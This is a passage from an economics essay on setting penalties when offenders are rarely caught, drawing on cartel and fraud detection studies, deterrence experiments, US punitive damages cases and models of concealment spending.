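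Harrington and Wei found the misreading in several published papers and admit that Harrington had made it too. They also found a brief to an American appeals court that cited these studies for the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. That claim may be true, but the studies can't support it. Such figures influence policy debates. For example, the American Antitrust Institute (2014) argued for tougher sentencing guidelines partly on the ground that authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels.

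Discovered cartels may not be typical, but the resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty about *d*. Unstable cartels often disappear before anyone notices them, which leaves too many long-lived ones in the sample. Cartels that are easy to spot are also overrepresented, and these tend to be short-lived. Harrington and Wei estimate that the two effects roughly cancel out in their data, leaving the average lifespan somewhere between 15% too low and 10% too high.

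### Catching the same firms twice

Ormosi used another method, borrowed from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught are marked, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught in a cartel as the marked fish, and looked at how often the Commission caught them again. Of the 492 firms in the data, 94 were repeat offenders.

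Ormosi estimates that the chance of catching a colluding firm was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. Unlike the lifespan method, Ormosi's method lets the chance vary from year to year. The estimates peak in 1993 and 1998, close to the introduction of American and European programmes that offer leniency to cartel members who confess.

The method depends heavily on what firms do after they get caught. A firm that never turns up again may have stopped colluding or learned to hide, and nobody can tell which from the data. By Ormosi's estimate, only 29% of firms remained available for recapture through the year after they were caught, compared with 88% per year after that. The estimated detection rates also cover only firms that the Commission caught at least once. Firms that it never caught were presumably harder to catch, so Ormosi treats the rates as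 upper limits for colluding firms in general.

Finland has rare records of cartels that had no need to hide, because they were legal there until the early 1990s and could enter themselves in a government register. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies 193 Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. The register showed a nationwide cartel at some point in 134 of them. After allowing for unrecorded cartels, the paper estimates that nearly all of Finnish manufacturing was in cartels by the end of the 1980s. This doesn't give a value of *p* for countries that ban cartels, since a ban deters some of them, but it strongly suggests that the few cartels that reach court are a minority of those that would exist without a ban.

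Davies and Ormosi estimate the harm cartels do rather than the number of cartels. On cautious assumptions, they find that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. If so, at most a third of the harm is detected, and the multiplier should be at least three.

American prosecutors do not seem to scale fines this way. In *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, Connor and Miller (2018) analysed the fines imposed on members of international cartels between 1996 and early 2010. The fines rose with the economic injury, in line with the theory, but did not follow its predictions about the probability of detection and conviction.

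### A sudden increase in scrutiny

Researchers can estimate the total number of offences from a natural experiment that exposes nearly all of them in one group. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American accounting firms. After the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for hidden problems. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking.

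The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and all the fraud at the former Andersen clients came out, the share of fraud normally detected equals the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the others, the share would be one-third.

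The answer varies with the definition of fraud. The multipliers in the last column assume that every detected fraud leads to a penalty.

| Measure of fraud | Cases exposed | Share normally detected | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 3.0 |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% | 2.1 |
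| Enforcement releases by the federal securities regulator | 59 | 52% | 1.9 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because a new auditor would be likely to find these problems. Combining them gives a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. With a multiplier of three, the expected penalty would be between 0.72*h* and 1.35*h*. That range is unusually precise for a hidden offence, but it still allows a sizeable error in either direction.

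Fairly good evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000, they never looked more fraudulent than other companies. The gap between the groups also largely disappeared in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded.

Some fraud at the former Andersen clients surely stayed hidden, contrary to the assumption that it all came out, and this makes normal detection look better than it is. The extra attention that all companies received after Enron has the same effect. The true share of fraud that is detected is therefore below the estimate, and the multiplier should be higher.

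The offences in the study are also only alleged, since the companies settled and no court ruled on intent, and companies can restate their accounts without having committed fraud. The choice of data and definitions changes the estimate. In a 2014 draft that relied on the same event, the three economists put the share detected at one-quarter, which would make the multiplier four.

### Auditing at random

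Tax agencies can estimate how many taxpayers underreport their income more directly, by auditing a random sample of returns. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 returns and find that 200 understate income. If ordinary enforcement penalises 10 taxpayers in every 1,000, *p* is 10/200, or 5%. The random sample includes people whom nobody suspected, so it avoids the main problem with working from caught cases.

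Auditing a sample of tax returns can still miss some evasion. If an auditor overlooks income in a foreign account, that return counts as honest, so the estimated number of evaders is too low and the estimated probability of detection, *p*, is too high. Adding more returns to the sample won't fix this, because auditors will miss the same kind of income in those returns too.

The method also requires a list to sample from. Tax agencies can sample the returns that taxpayers are required to file, but there is no comparable list of secret cartels or of hard-to-trace harms by AI systems.

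Random audits, the Andersen study and Ormosi's method all tend to overstate *p*, because each misses the offences that are hardest to find. A regulator can treat a multiplier based on their estimates as a minimum, but has little idea how much higher the right multiplier is.

### What offenders believe

Offenders act on what they believe *p* to be, so even a perfect estimate of *p* would not be enough. If the true probability is 25% but a firm thinks it is 5%, the firm treats a penalty of 4*h* as an expected cost of only 0.2*h*. Such ignorance seems to be common. According to *How to Punish a Corporation*, research in corporate settings shows that offenders don't know how the law is enforced or how certain or severe punishment is.

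People's mistakes about their chance of being caught cause problems even if their beliefs are right on average. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, doubt that most people would know that their chance of a ticket is 2.74% for double-parking and 0.89% for speeding (illustrative figures). In their model, half of all people overestimate the chance and half underestimate it by the same amount.

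In their example, an act does harm of 10, and the state can impose either a penalty of 500 with a probability of 2% or a penalty of 100 with a probability of 10%. The expected penalty is 10 either way, so by the usual formula the two policies deter equally well. Now suppose everyone's guess of the probability is off by one percentage point.

| Policy | Expected penalty for those who guess too low | Expected penalty for those who guess too high |
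|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of paying 500 | 5 | 15 |
| 10% chance of paying 100 | 9 | 11 |

If people misjudge the probability of detection *p* by *e*, they act as if the expected penalty were (*p* ± *e*)*F*, where *F* is the fine. When the fine is set so that *pF* equals the harm *h*, the penalty they perceive is *h* ± *eF*, so a higher fine magnifies their error. If offenders' gains are spread evenly, the loss to society grows with the square of *eF*, so the same error in beliefs causes 25 times as much loss when the fine is five times as high.

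Bebchuk and Kaplow's argument can hold even if the mistake grows beyond one percentage point as *p* rises, because it depends on the mistake's size relative to *p*. One point is half of 2%, so the policy with the 10% chance does better as long as people's guesses at 10% are off by less than five points. The argument therefore requires people to make proportionally larger mistakes about small probabilities, which Bebchuk and Kaplow thought plausible and called for research to test. Raising *p* also costs money, so the policy with the lower fine is better only if the improvement in behaviour is worth the extra spending.

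Their argument concerns a state that can choose both *p* and the fine. If *p* is fixed at 2%, mistaken beliefs about *p* still lower the best fine, for the same reason that the regulator who was unsure of *p* did better with 4.6*h* than with 6.7*h*. In their example, with evenly spread gains, the best fine falls from 500 to 400. If people underestimate *p* on average, the best fine rises again.

### Certainty against severity

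The multiplier principle is based on the assumption that a rare, heavy penalty deters as well as a certain, lighter one. Becker's crime figures were evidence against this, and criminologists commonly believe that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from crime statistics. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) summarizes that literature as finding that the certainty and severity of punishment both reduce crime, but that certainty has the larger and more significant effect. But the statistics have serious weaknesses. For example, a crime wave can overwhelm the police and lower the share of offences they solve, which makes it look as if low certainty caused the crime.

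Because the true number of offences is unknown, researchers usually measure the certainty of punishment as punishments divided by recorded offences. If the police start recording more of the offences that happen, the recorded crime rate rises and measured certainty falls, even though actual crime and actual certainty haven't changed. That alone would make certainty seem to deter crime more than it does.

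Field evidence on companies is thinner and mixed. Friesen cites a 2005 study of American water pollution by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, in which past fines deterred plants more than inspections did. But they measured fines by whether any firm had been fined in the preceding year. News of a fine may persuade other managers that punishment is likely as well as costly, so the result doesn't clearly show that the severity of punishment deters more than its likelihood.

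Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter sets the probability of detection and sees every violation. Friesen ran one with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, the students chose between paying to comply with a regulation and violating it at the risk of an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the probability of inspection and the fine while keeping the expected penalty constant, and found that a larger fine deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in that probability.

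The students' attitude to risk fits this result. They also chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and their choices showed that 83% disliked risk, which makes a rare but heavy fine a stronger deterrent.

Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, also found that severity had the larger effect, in a game where players could be fined for not contributing to a common fund. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021), in *The relative effectiveness of punishment severity and risk of apprehension*, got a different result. Their participants reported their own quiz scores and cheated less when they were more likely to be caught, even though the only punishment was losing the gain.

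The conflict may arise because criminals are unlike students. In a 1995 experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, described by Friesen, students responded more to a larger fine and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection, as one would expect if prisoners like risk. But when Block and Gerety measured attitudes to risk directly, using hypothetical choices, they found no difference between the groups. Mungan's *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (2017) offers a theoretical model that reconciles the experiments with the criminologists' view.

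Beliefs about the chance of being caught probably explain part of the conflict too. Friesen's students knew the chance of an inspection, while a burglar has to guess. Someone who is told they face a 5% chance of a ruinous fine may take it very seriously, but give no thought to a fine they have never heard of anyone paying. The crime statistics also mostly compare prison terms of different lengths, and adding a sixth year to a five-year sentence may matter much less to an offender than adding 20% to a fine.

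The laboratory results are therefore the better guide to a company whose lawyers know how often the authorities catch violations. If its managers dislike risk as much as the students did, a penalty of *h*/*p* would deter them slightly too much. When even the enforcer does not know the detection rate for an offence, offenders are guessing too, and the field evidence is more relevant. Determining which case applies to a given industry requires measuring what its managers believe. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, began to do this by presenting hypothetical enforcement scenarios to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the American Clean Water Act.

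## How high a penalty can go

A risk-neutral offender responds only to the product of *p* and *F*, so a 10% chance of paying $1,000 deters as much as a 1% chance of paying $10,000. Catching one offender in ten takes far more inspectors and court time than catching one in a hundred, while a bigger fine costs the state little more to impose. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the state should cut *p* almost to zero and raise *F* enough to keep the product the same.

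Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth, and the argument then leads to a fine of everything the offender owns. With any smaller fine, the state could still raise *F*, lower *p* in proportion and spend less on enforcement. If double parking does $10 of harm and drivers own $10,000 each, the argument implies that the state should take $10,000 from one double-parker in a thousand.

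By the same reasoning, the state should set the expected penalty slightly below the harm. If the two were equal, the penalty would only just deter people whose gain is almost as large as the harm. Society loses almost nothing if these people go ahead, and a slightly lower *p* saves money.

Becker thought English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries might have punished harshly but caught few offenders because they wanted to save on policing. Modern states mostly don't do this. Polinsky and Shavell note that most American parking fines were under $50 when they wrote, and that the usual penalty for underpaid income tax was 20% of the shortfall. With 1.7% of returns audited in 1995, a taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents. They conclude that the state could double many fines and spend less on enforcement.

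One reason not to set every fine at the maximum is that the same patrol catches many kinds of offence. A police officer sees people littering, speeding and running red lights, so the state can't lower *p* for littering without also lowering it for dangerous driving. Suppose *p* is 5% for every offence and each driver owns $10,000. The fine should then be $400 for littering that does $20 of harm, and the full $10,000 for speeding that does $500 of harm. Anything more harmful is already underdeterred, and lowering *p* would make that worse. The multiplier principle therefore still sets the fines for lesser offences, well below the maximum.

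### People who dislike risk

People who dislike risk are easier to deter, but those who offend anyway bear a burden that brings the state no revenue.

*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) shows that this can justify a fine below the maximum even for acts such as tax evasion, where the harm is at least as large as the gain. In one example, with the paper's units read as thousands of dollars, everyone has $12,000 and the act does $1,000 of harm. Nine in ten people would gain $100 from the act, and the rest would gain $1,000. Catching offenders gets expensive so quickly that stopping the people who would gain $1,000 isn't worth the money.

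In this example, the best policy is a 0.6% chance of a $9,840 fine, although the state could collect up to about $11,900. The expected fine is only $59, but it deters people who would gain $100 from the act because they dislike the risk so much. A fine of $11,900 would let the state cut the probability of detection, *p*, to about 0.44% and save on enforcement. But the people who still commit the act would bear more risk, and that outweighs the saving.

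When catching offenders is cheap enough for the state to deter everyone, the maximum fine is again best, because nobody pays it. Kaplow also doubts that risk aversion explains very small fines, because raising a parking fine slightly adds hardly any financial risk. The argument from risk aversion is probably also weaker for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms, though its managers may well dislike risk.

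### Punishing the innocent

If people are risk-neutral, the chance of punishing innocent people is not a reason to keep penalties down. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can still double the fine and halve *p*. Innocent people then pay twice as much half as often, which costs them the same on average.

Punishing innocent people by mistake matters much more if people dislike risk, because those who obey the law usually far outnumber those who break it, and each faces some chance of a ruinous fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observes that an agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody limited how many innocent people it convicted. He counts the cost of defending the innocent as part of the cost of enforcement, regardless of who pays for it.

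An enforcer that doesn't bear this cost will choose the wrong penalty, according to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. Their model covers institutions such as a lender that scores applicants partly on what they report about themselves. The firm in this model is the enforcer, and the applicants are the potential offenders. The firm audits claims and penalises lies, but its audits also flag some honest applicants. The model uses these symbols:

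- *p* is the chance that an audit catches a lie.
- Δ is the difference for the applicant between being accepted and being caught, so it includes the lost loan and any penalty on top.
- *D* is the applicant's gain from lying, compared with the best honest option.
- *q* is the share of applicants who are honest and qualified, and α*p* is the chance that an audit wrongly flags one of them.
- *c* is the cost of auditing, so that auditing at rate *p* costs *cp*.
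- κ is the weight on the harm of a false accusation, which is κΔ²/2 for each person wrongly accused.

Applicants stop lying once *p*Δ reaches *D*. Every combination with *p*Δ = *D* therefore deters equally well, and *p* equals *D*/Δ. If a correct decision about every applicant is worth 1, the firm's payoff is

1 − (*q*α + *c*)*D*/Δ.

The firm loses when it rejects honest applicants by mistake and when it pays for audits. Both losses shrink as Δ grows, because a larger penalty lets the firm audit less. It therefore picks the largest penalty allowed and the fewest audits.

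A social planner also subtracts the harm to the people wrongly accused, which comes to κ*q*α*D*Δ/2 and grows with the penalty. The planner's best penalty is

Δ* = √(2(*q*α + *c*) / (κ*q*α)),

provided that this is within the permitted range. For one of their simulations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti set α at 0.16, *c* at 0.12 and κ at 0.22, with half the applicants qualified and a largest permitted Δ of 8. Putting those values into the formulas, with *D* at 0.85, gives these results:

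| | Firm's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, Δ | 8 | 4.8 |
| Chance of catching a lie, *p* | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Cost of audits and mistaken rejections | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| Harm to people wrongly accused | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Total cost to society | 0.081 | 0.071 |

The firm accuses fewer honest people than the planner would, because it audits less. But each false accusation does 2.8 times as much harm, so society is worse off.

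This assumes that harm to the accused grows faster than the penalty. If doubling the penalty only doubled the harm, the planner would choose the maximum penalty, as with risk-neutral people. The assumption is reasonable when a penalty can make someone lose a home or a career, and less so for a fine that a large company can easily afford.

The planner's formula does not include the applicant's gain from lying, *D*. If lying becomes more profitable, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti would have the planner audit more and leave the penalty unchanged.

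### When a worse offence costs no more

If the state sets every fine at the maximum, an offender has no reason to choose the less harmful of two crimes. Stigler gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for minor assault is death, an assailant has no added reason to stop short of murder. Stigler uses the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement attached to the worse act. The idea is close to Bentham's rule that every part of the mischief should carry its own punishment.

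Stigler also notes that each additional crime brings another chance of getting caught. If each theft carries a 10% chance of conviction, a thief who steals ten times has about a 65% chance of being convicted at least once, compared with 10% for a thief who takes the same total in one theft. Setting the same maximum penalty for thefts of any size therefore favours a few large thefts over many small ones.

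The multiplier principle avoids the problem as long as offenders can pay. Polinsky and Shavell describe a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter has the right incentive for each gallon. The problem arises when the penalty for the worse act reaches the ceiling and the penalty for the lesser act does not.

Suppose a firm owns $100,000 and *p* is 10%. It can dump a little waste, which does $5,000 of harm, or a lot, which does $20,000. The formula sets fines of $50,000 and $200,000, but the firm can pay only $100,000 of the second. It would gain $6,000 from the small dump and $13,000 from the large one.

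| Fine for the small dump | Firm's net gain, small dump | Firm's net gain, large dump | Firm's choice | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | Large | −$7,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Small | +$1,000 |

Lowering the fine for the small dump makes the firm switch to it. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when the fine for the worse act is already at its maximum and offenders can choose between the two acts, the best fine for the lesser act is below *h*/*p*. The lower fine also leads some firms to dump waste when they would otherwise have dumped nothing, which limits how far it should fall. The state can avoid this trade-off if it can spend more on catching those who commit the worse offence, as when police put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill.

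### The least workable probability of detection

Let *F*max be the penalty ceiling, the most that the state can impose and actually collect. The offender's assets may set it, or a statute, as in some AI laws, or a constitution. The multiplier principle needs a penalty of *h*/*p*, so it works only if *h*/*p* is no larger than *F*max. Rearranging gives the smallest probability of punishment at which the penalty can still do its job:

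*p* = *h*/*F*max.

The largest usable multiplier is the same fraction upside down, *F*max/*h*.

| Harm | Penalty ceiling | Largest multiplier | Least workable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1 million | 20 | 5% |
| $6 million | $60 million | 10 | 10% |
| $6 million | $24 million | 4 | 25% |
| $6 million | $10 million | 1.7 | 60% |
| $6 million | $5 million | 0.83 | None |

In the bottom row the formula gives 120%, which is impossible. Even if the authorities caught every offender, the penalty would fall $1 million short of the harm. The worst imaginable AI disasters belong in this row, since their harm could exceed any company's assets.

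If the probability of detection, *p*, is too low for even the maximum penalty, *F*max, to make the expected penalty equal the harm, the best available penalty is *F*max, and the expected penalty is *pF*max. For example, if the leaking plant does $6 million of harm, its owner can pay at most $10 million and *p* is 25%, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, or 42% of the harm. Raising *p* is then the only way to increase the expected penalty, unless the state can raise the maximum or add a sanction other than a fine.

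The lowest workable *p* rises if courts also penalise a share *e* of the people who refrain. Only the difference between *p* and *e* then deters, so *p* has to be at least *e* + *h*/*F*max. With a 5% chance of wrongful punishment, the 25% in the third row becomes 30%.

Imposing a fine also costs money. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that the offender should pay this cost too, because the offence caused it. If *k* is the cost of imposing one fine, the right penalty is *h*/*p* + *k*. For $10,000 of harm, a 50% chance of punishment and a $3,000 cost, the fine should be $23,000. The lowest workable *p* becomes *h*/(*F*max − *k*).

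*k* excludes money spent on patrols or testing lake water, because the state spends it whether or not anyone offends. If larger fines make offenders fight harder or hide their assets, *k* rises with the fine, and the best fine is somewhat below *h*/*p* + *k*.

### Injurers who cannot pay

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the penalty it would owe. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* gives the standard analysis. Such an injurer treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. It therefore takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity and has less reason to buy liability insurance, since a policy would mostly cover losses it would never have paid.

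Suppose the firm with the leaking plant owns $4 million and always has to pay for a leak. The alteration that reduces the damage from $6 million to $5 million now saves the firm nothing, because it loses $4 million either way. A device that halved the 1% risk of a $6 million leak would be worth $30,000 to society and would save the firm $20,000. So limited assets weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, but they can remove the incentive to make an accident less severe.

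A small penalty deters more under a fault rule, because a firm that takes enough care pays nothing. For the $10,000 alteration, a firm that can pay $24 million needs to face a 25% chance of paying under strict liability. Under a fault rule, a chance of about 4% is enough, since 4.2% of 1% of $24 million is about $10,000.

The state can also penalise the risk instead of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell consider a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If inspectors always find such tanks, a $1 million penalty for using one deters as well as a $10 million penalty after a rupture, and an owner who could never pay the larger penalty might be able to pay the smaller one. But this requires estimating the risk before anything has gone wrong.

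An employee who causes harm may be unable to pay the fine, so Polinsky and Shavell would make the employer pay whatever the employee can't. A firm may still have trouble controlling its staff, because the most it can do to punish them is cut their pay or dismiss them. The threat of prison for employees can then be useful even if the firm can pay in full.

When an offender can't pay a large enough fine, the main substitute is generally prison. Prison costs society a great deal, while a fine only transfers money from the offender to the state, so the state should impose the largest fine the offender can pay before adding a prison term. This helps to explain why the law imprisons burglars, who are hard to catch and usually poor.

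Offenders can also pretend to be poor. For a state that audits some of those who say they can't pay, Polinsky and Shavell derive a penalty for lying that follows the usual formula, the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. With a $20,000 fine and audits of one claim in four, someone caught hiding assets should pay $80,000, but this works only if the person has that much.

### Ceilings in American courts

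American constitutional law limits punitive damages. As Calandrillo recounts, the Supreme Court in 1989 rejected a challenge based on the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. It later set limits under the guarantee of due process, which it reads as prohibiting "grossly excessive" awards.

The limits are ratios of punitive damages to compensation. Under the multiplier principle, that ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so a ratio of *r* corresponds to a probability of punishment of 1/(1 + *r*). The table applies this to five well-known cases, using the awards as they stood when each case reached the court that made the ruling.

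| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | *p* that would justify it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW v. Gore (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | 0.2% | Struck down |
| State Farm v. Campbell (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | 0.7% | Struck down |
| Mathias v. Accor (2003) | $5,000 | $186,000 | 37 | 2.6% | Upheld |
| Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 | 1% | Sent back |
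| Exxon v. Baker (2008) | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | 4.9 | 17% | Cut to a ratio of one |

In the first of these cases, Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, found out that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury awarded $4 million, which matches his lawyer's argument that BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars for $4,000 too much each. This calculation effectively applies the multiplier principle. Alabama's supreme court halved the award, and the US Supreme Court found even $2 million excessive. It told courts to weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the penalties for comparable misconduct.

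The Court accepted that a higher ratio may be justified if an injury is hard to detect. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the framework made an ad hoc judgment about fairness look like legal analysis.

State Farm v. Campbell raised the principle more directly. Utah's supreme court had defended the $145 million award partly by arguing that State Farm, an insurer, would be punished for its hidden practices in at most one case in 50,000. Taken literally, that probability would call for a penalty of $50 billion. The US Supreme Court repeated its exception for injuries that are hard to detect but gave this estimate no weight. It said few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

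A ratio of nine means a multiplier of ten, so the lowest workable *p* under that guideline is 10%. For harms that courts penalise less often than that, a civil award within the guideline deters too little, even if the defendant could easily pay more.

Philip Morris v. Williams may be a bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. The Court held that a jury may consider harm to people outside the case when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for that harm.

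This conflicts with the simple reading of the formula, in which the punitive part of the award equals the harm from the cases that escaped detection. A defender of the multiplier can answer that the award punishes only the act at issue in the case, and that the multiplier corrects for the odds the defendant faced when it acted. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so much depends on how a lawyer explains it to the jury. The ruling also has an economic justification, because people outside the case may sue later, and the defendant would then pay twice for the same harm.

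Exxon v. Baker arose from the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska. The Supreme Court limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation, as a rule of maritime law rather than of the Constitution. The spill was certain to be noticed and traced to Exxon, so the chance of escaping liability gives little reason for any punitive damages.

Calandrillo, who contributed to a brief against Exxon in the case, argues for punitive damages on other grounds. Maritime law did not compensate for emotional distress, harm unknown at the time of the trial, or much of the loss to fishermen and tourism. If courts count only half the harm, the defendant has as little incentive to take care as if it paid for all the harm but only half the time.

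The clearest judicial use of the multiplier is Mathias v. Accor, a federal appeals case about bedbugs in a Chicago motel. The motel had turned down an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500 and kept renting rooms it knew were infested. Two guests each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner, whose 1972 textbook had suggested that injurers' escape from liability could justify punitive damages, upheld the awards. He reasoned that an injurer who gets caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught.

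However, Posner never estimated *p*. The jury seems to have based its figure on the number of rooms, since the motel had 191 and each guest received $191,000 in total. Posner also gave reasons unrelated to undetected harm, including the difficulty of finding a lawyer for a $5,000 claim against a rich defendant. So even in this case, the multiplier helped justify a large award but did not determine its size.

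### Resistance from the people who impose penalties

Ordinary people don't seem to want penalties scaled up when detection is unlikely. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked people to set penalties in cases that differed in how likely the wrongdoer was to get caught. The penalties did not rise as detection became less likely. When asked directly, most people also rejected a policy of adjusting penalties to the chance of detection. People apparently punish according to how outrageous they find the conduct, and a low chance of detection does not make it more outrageous.

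A legislature or an agency can get around this by fixing the multiplier in advance, so that jurors decide only whether the defendant is liable. But jurors may then refuse to find liability. Becker suspected that judges and juries hesitate to convict when punishments are very high, and noted that English courts had seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Eberhard Feess and co-authors found that people were less willing to impose a high fine when they weren't sure the suspect was guilty.

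If the probability of punishment falls as the fine rises, a larger fine can deter less than a smaller one. Suppose courts convict half of guilty defendants when the fine is $20,000 but only a fifth when it is $40,000. The expected fine for a guilty defendant then drops from $10,000 to $8,000. An official who recalculated the multiplier from the new conviction rate would set an even higher fine, which might reduce convictions further.

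Reluctance to convict also limits how high a fine can usefully go, and this limit can be well below what the offender could pay. The limit is reached when raising the fine further would reduce deterrence through lost convictions as much as it would increase deterrence through severity. Polinsky and Shavell show that before that point the best fine is somewhat above *h*/*p* + *k*, because with a lower *p* the state pays to impose fewer fines. Past that point, the best fine is below *h*/*p* + *k*.

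Jurors' hesitation over doubtful cases is partly justified, because demanding stronger evidence before imposing a ruinous penalty protects innocent people, whom the basic formula leaves out.

### Whether multiplied penalties are fair

Many people think a punishment should fit the act. If two firms cause identical leaks but only one is in a region with few inspectors, the multiplier principle gives that firm the larger penalty, though it did nothing worse. This objection gets stronger as *p* falls, because the penalty exceeds the harm by more.

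Polinsky and Shavell include people's concern for fair penalties in the calculation of welfare. In their account, the fair penalty depends on how bad the act was and not on *p*, and the best penalty is a compromise between the fair one and the one that deters best. If people would accept no more than a $100 fine for double parking, the state must catch one offender in ten, instead of one in a thousand, to reach an expected penalty of $10.

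Keeping fines low for the sake of fairness is expensive, but it doesn't always lead to more enforcement. When fines are low, catching one more offender adds less deterrence, so the state may decide that the offence isn't worth policing so heavily.

People may also object to the inequality itself, since a few offenders pay an enormous amount and others who did the same thing pay nothing. For this objection, the remedy is clearly higher detection and lower penalties. Becker measured the inequality by the standard deviation of penalties divided by their average, which is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). It is zero when every offender pays, 1.7 when a quarter do and almost 10 when one in a hundred does.

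Polinsky and Shavell treat fairness as a preference, so a large enough gain in deterrence can always outweigh the unfairness of a penalty, and the objection would disappear if the public stopped minding. This won't satisfy someone who believes that people have a right not to suffer more than they deserve, and who would say that what an offender deserves doesn't depend on whether the public minds.

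The objection is weaker when the offender is a company, since a company does not suffer as a person does. But a corporate fine falls largely on shareholders and customers who had no part in the decision. Polinsky and Shavell suggest looking at what happens to the individuals responsible, such as a manager who loses a promotion. A fine of ten times the harm may be no harsher on them than a fine equal to the harm.

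## When offenders can lower the chance of being caught

In the earlier examples, the enforcer set the probability of punishment, *p*, or *p* fell because a firm behaved better. Offenders can also lower *p* without doing less harm, for instance by shredding documents, bribing witnesses or moving money through offshore companies. Such concealment becomes more valuable as the penalty rises. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) gives an example in which cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender if the fine is $100,000, and $2,000 if the fine is $200,000. A court that raises the fine because *p* is low therefore gives offenders a reason to lower *p* further.

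Beccaria had already seen the problem, as Sanchirico notes. He wrote that people facing a savage punishment commit further crimes to escape it.

### How much an offender spends on hiding

Suppose an offender spends *e* on hiding, which lowers its chance of paying the penalty to *p*(*e*). Its total cost of offending, or burden, is

*e* + *p*(*e*)*F*.

The burden is what deters. A person offends only if the gain is larger than the burden, and a firm will spend up to that amount on avoiding the harm. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, assume that the offender picks the level of hiding that makes this sum as small as possible. At that level,

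−*p*′(*e*)*F* = 1,

where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* changes as spending on hiding rises. In other words, the last dollar spent on hiding saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty. If the fine doubles, that dollar saves two, so the offender goes on spending until the return falls back to one.

Take an act that does $10 million of harm, and an offender that has a 25% chance of paying if it does nothing to hide. Measure *e* in millions of dollars and let *p* = 0.25/(1 + *e*), so that the first million halves the chance and $4 million cuts it to 5%. For any fine above $4 million, the condition gives

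1 + *e* = √*F*/2,  *p* = 1/(2√*F*),  burden = √*F* − 1.

Below $4 million, hiding costs more than it saves.

| Fine | Spending on hiding | *p* | Expected fine | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 0 | 25% | $1m | $1m |
| $40m | $2.16m | 7.9% | $3.16m | $5.32m |
| $121m | $4.5m | 4.5% | $5.5m | $10m |
| $400m | $9m | 2.5% | $10m | $19m |

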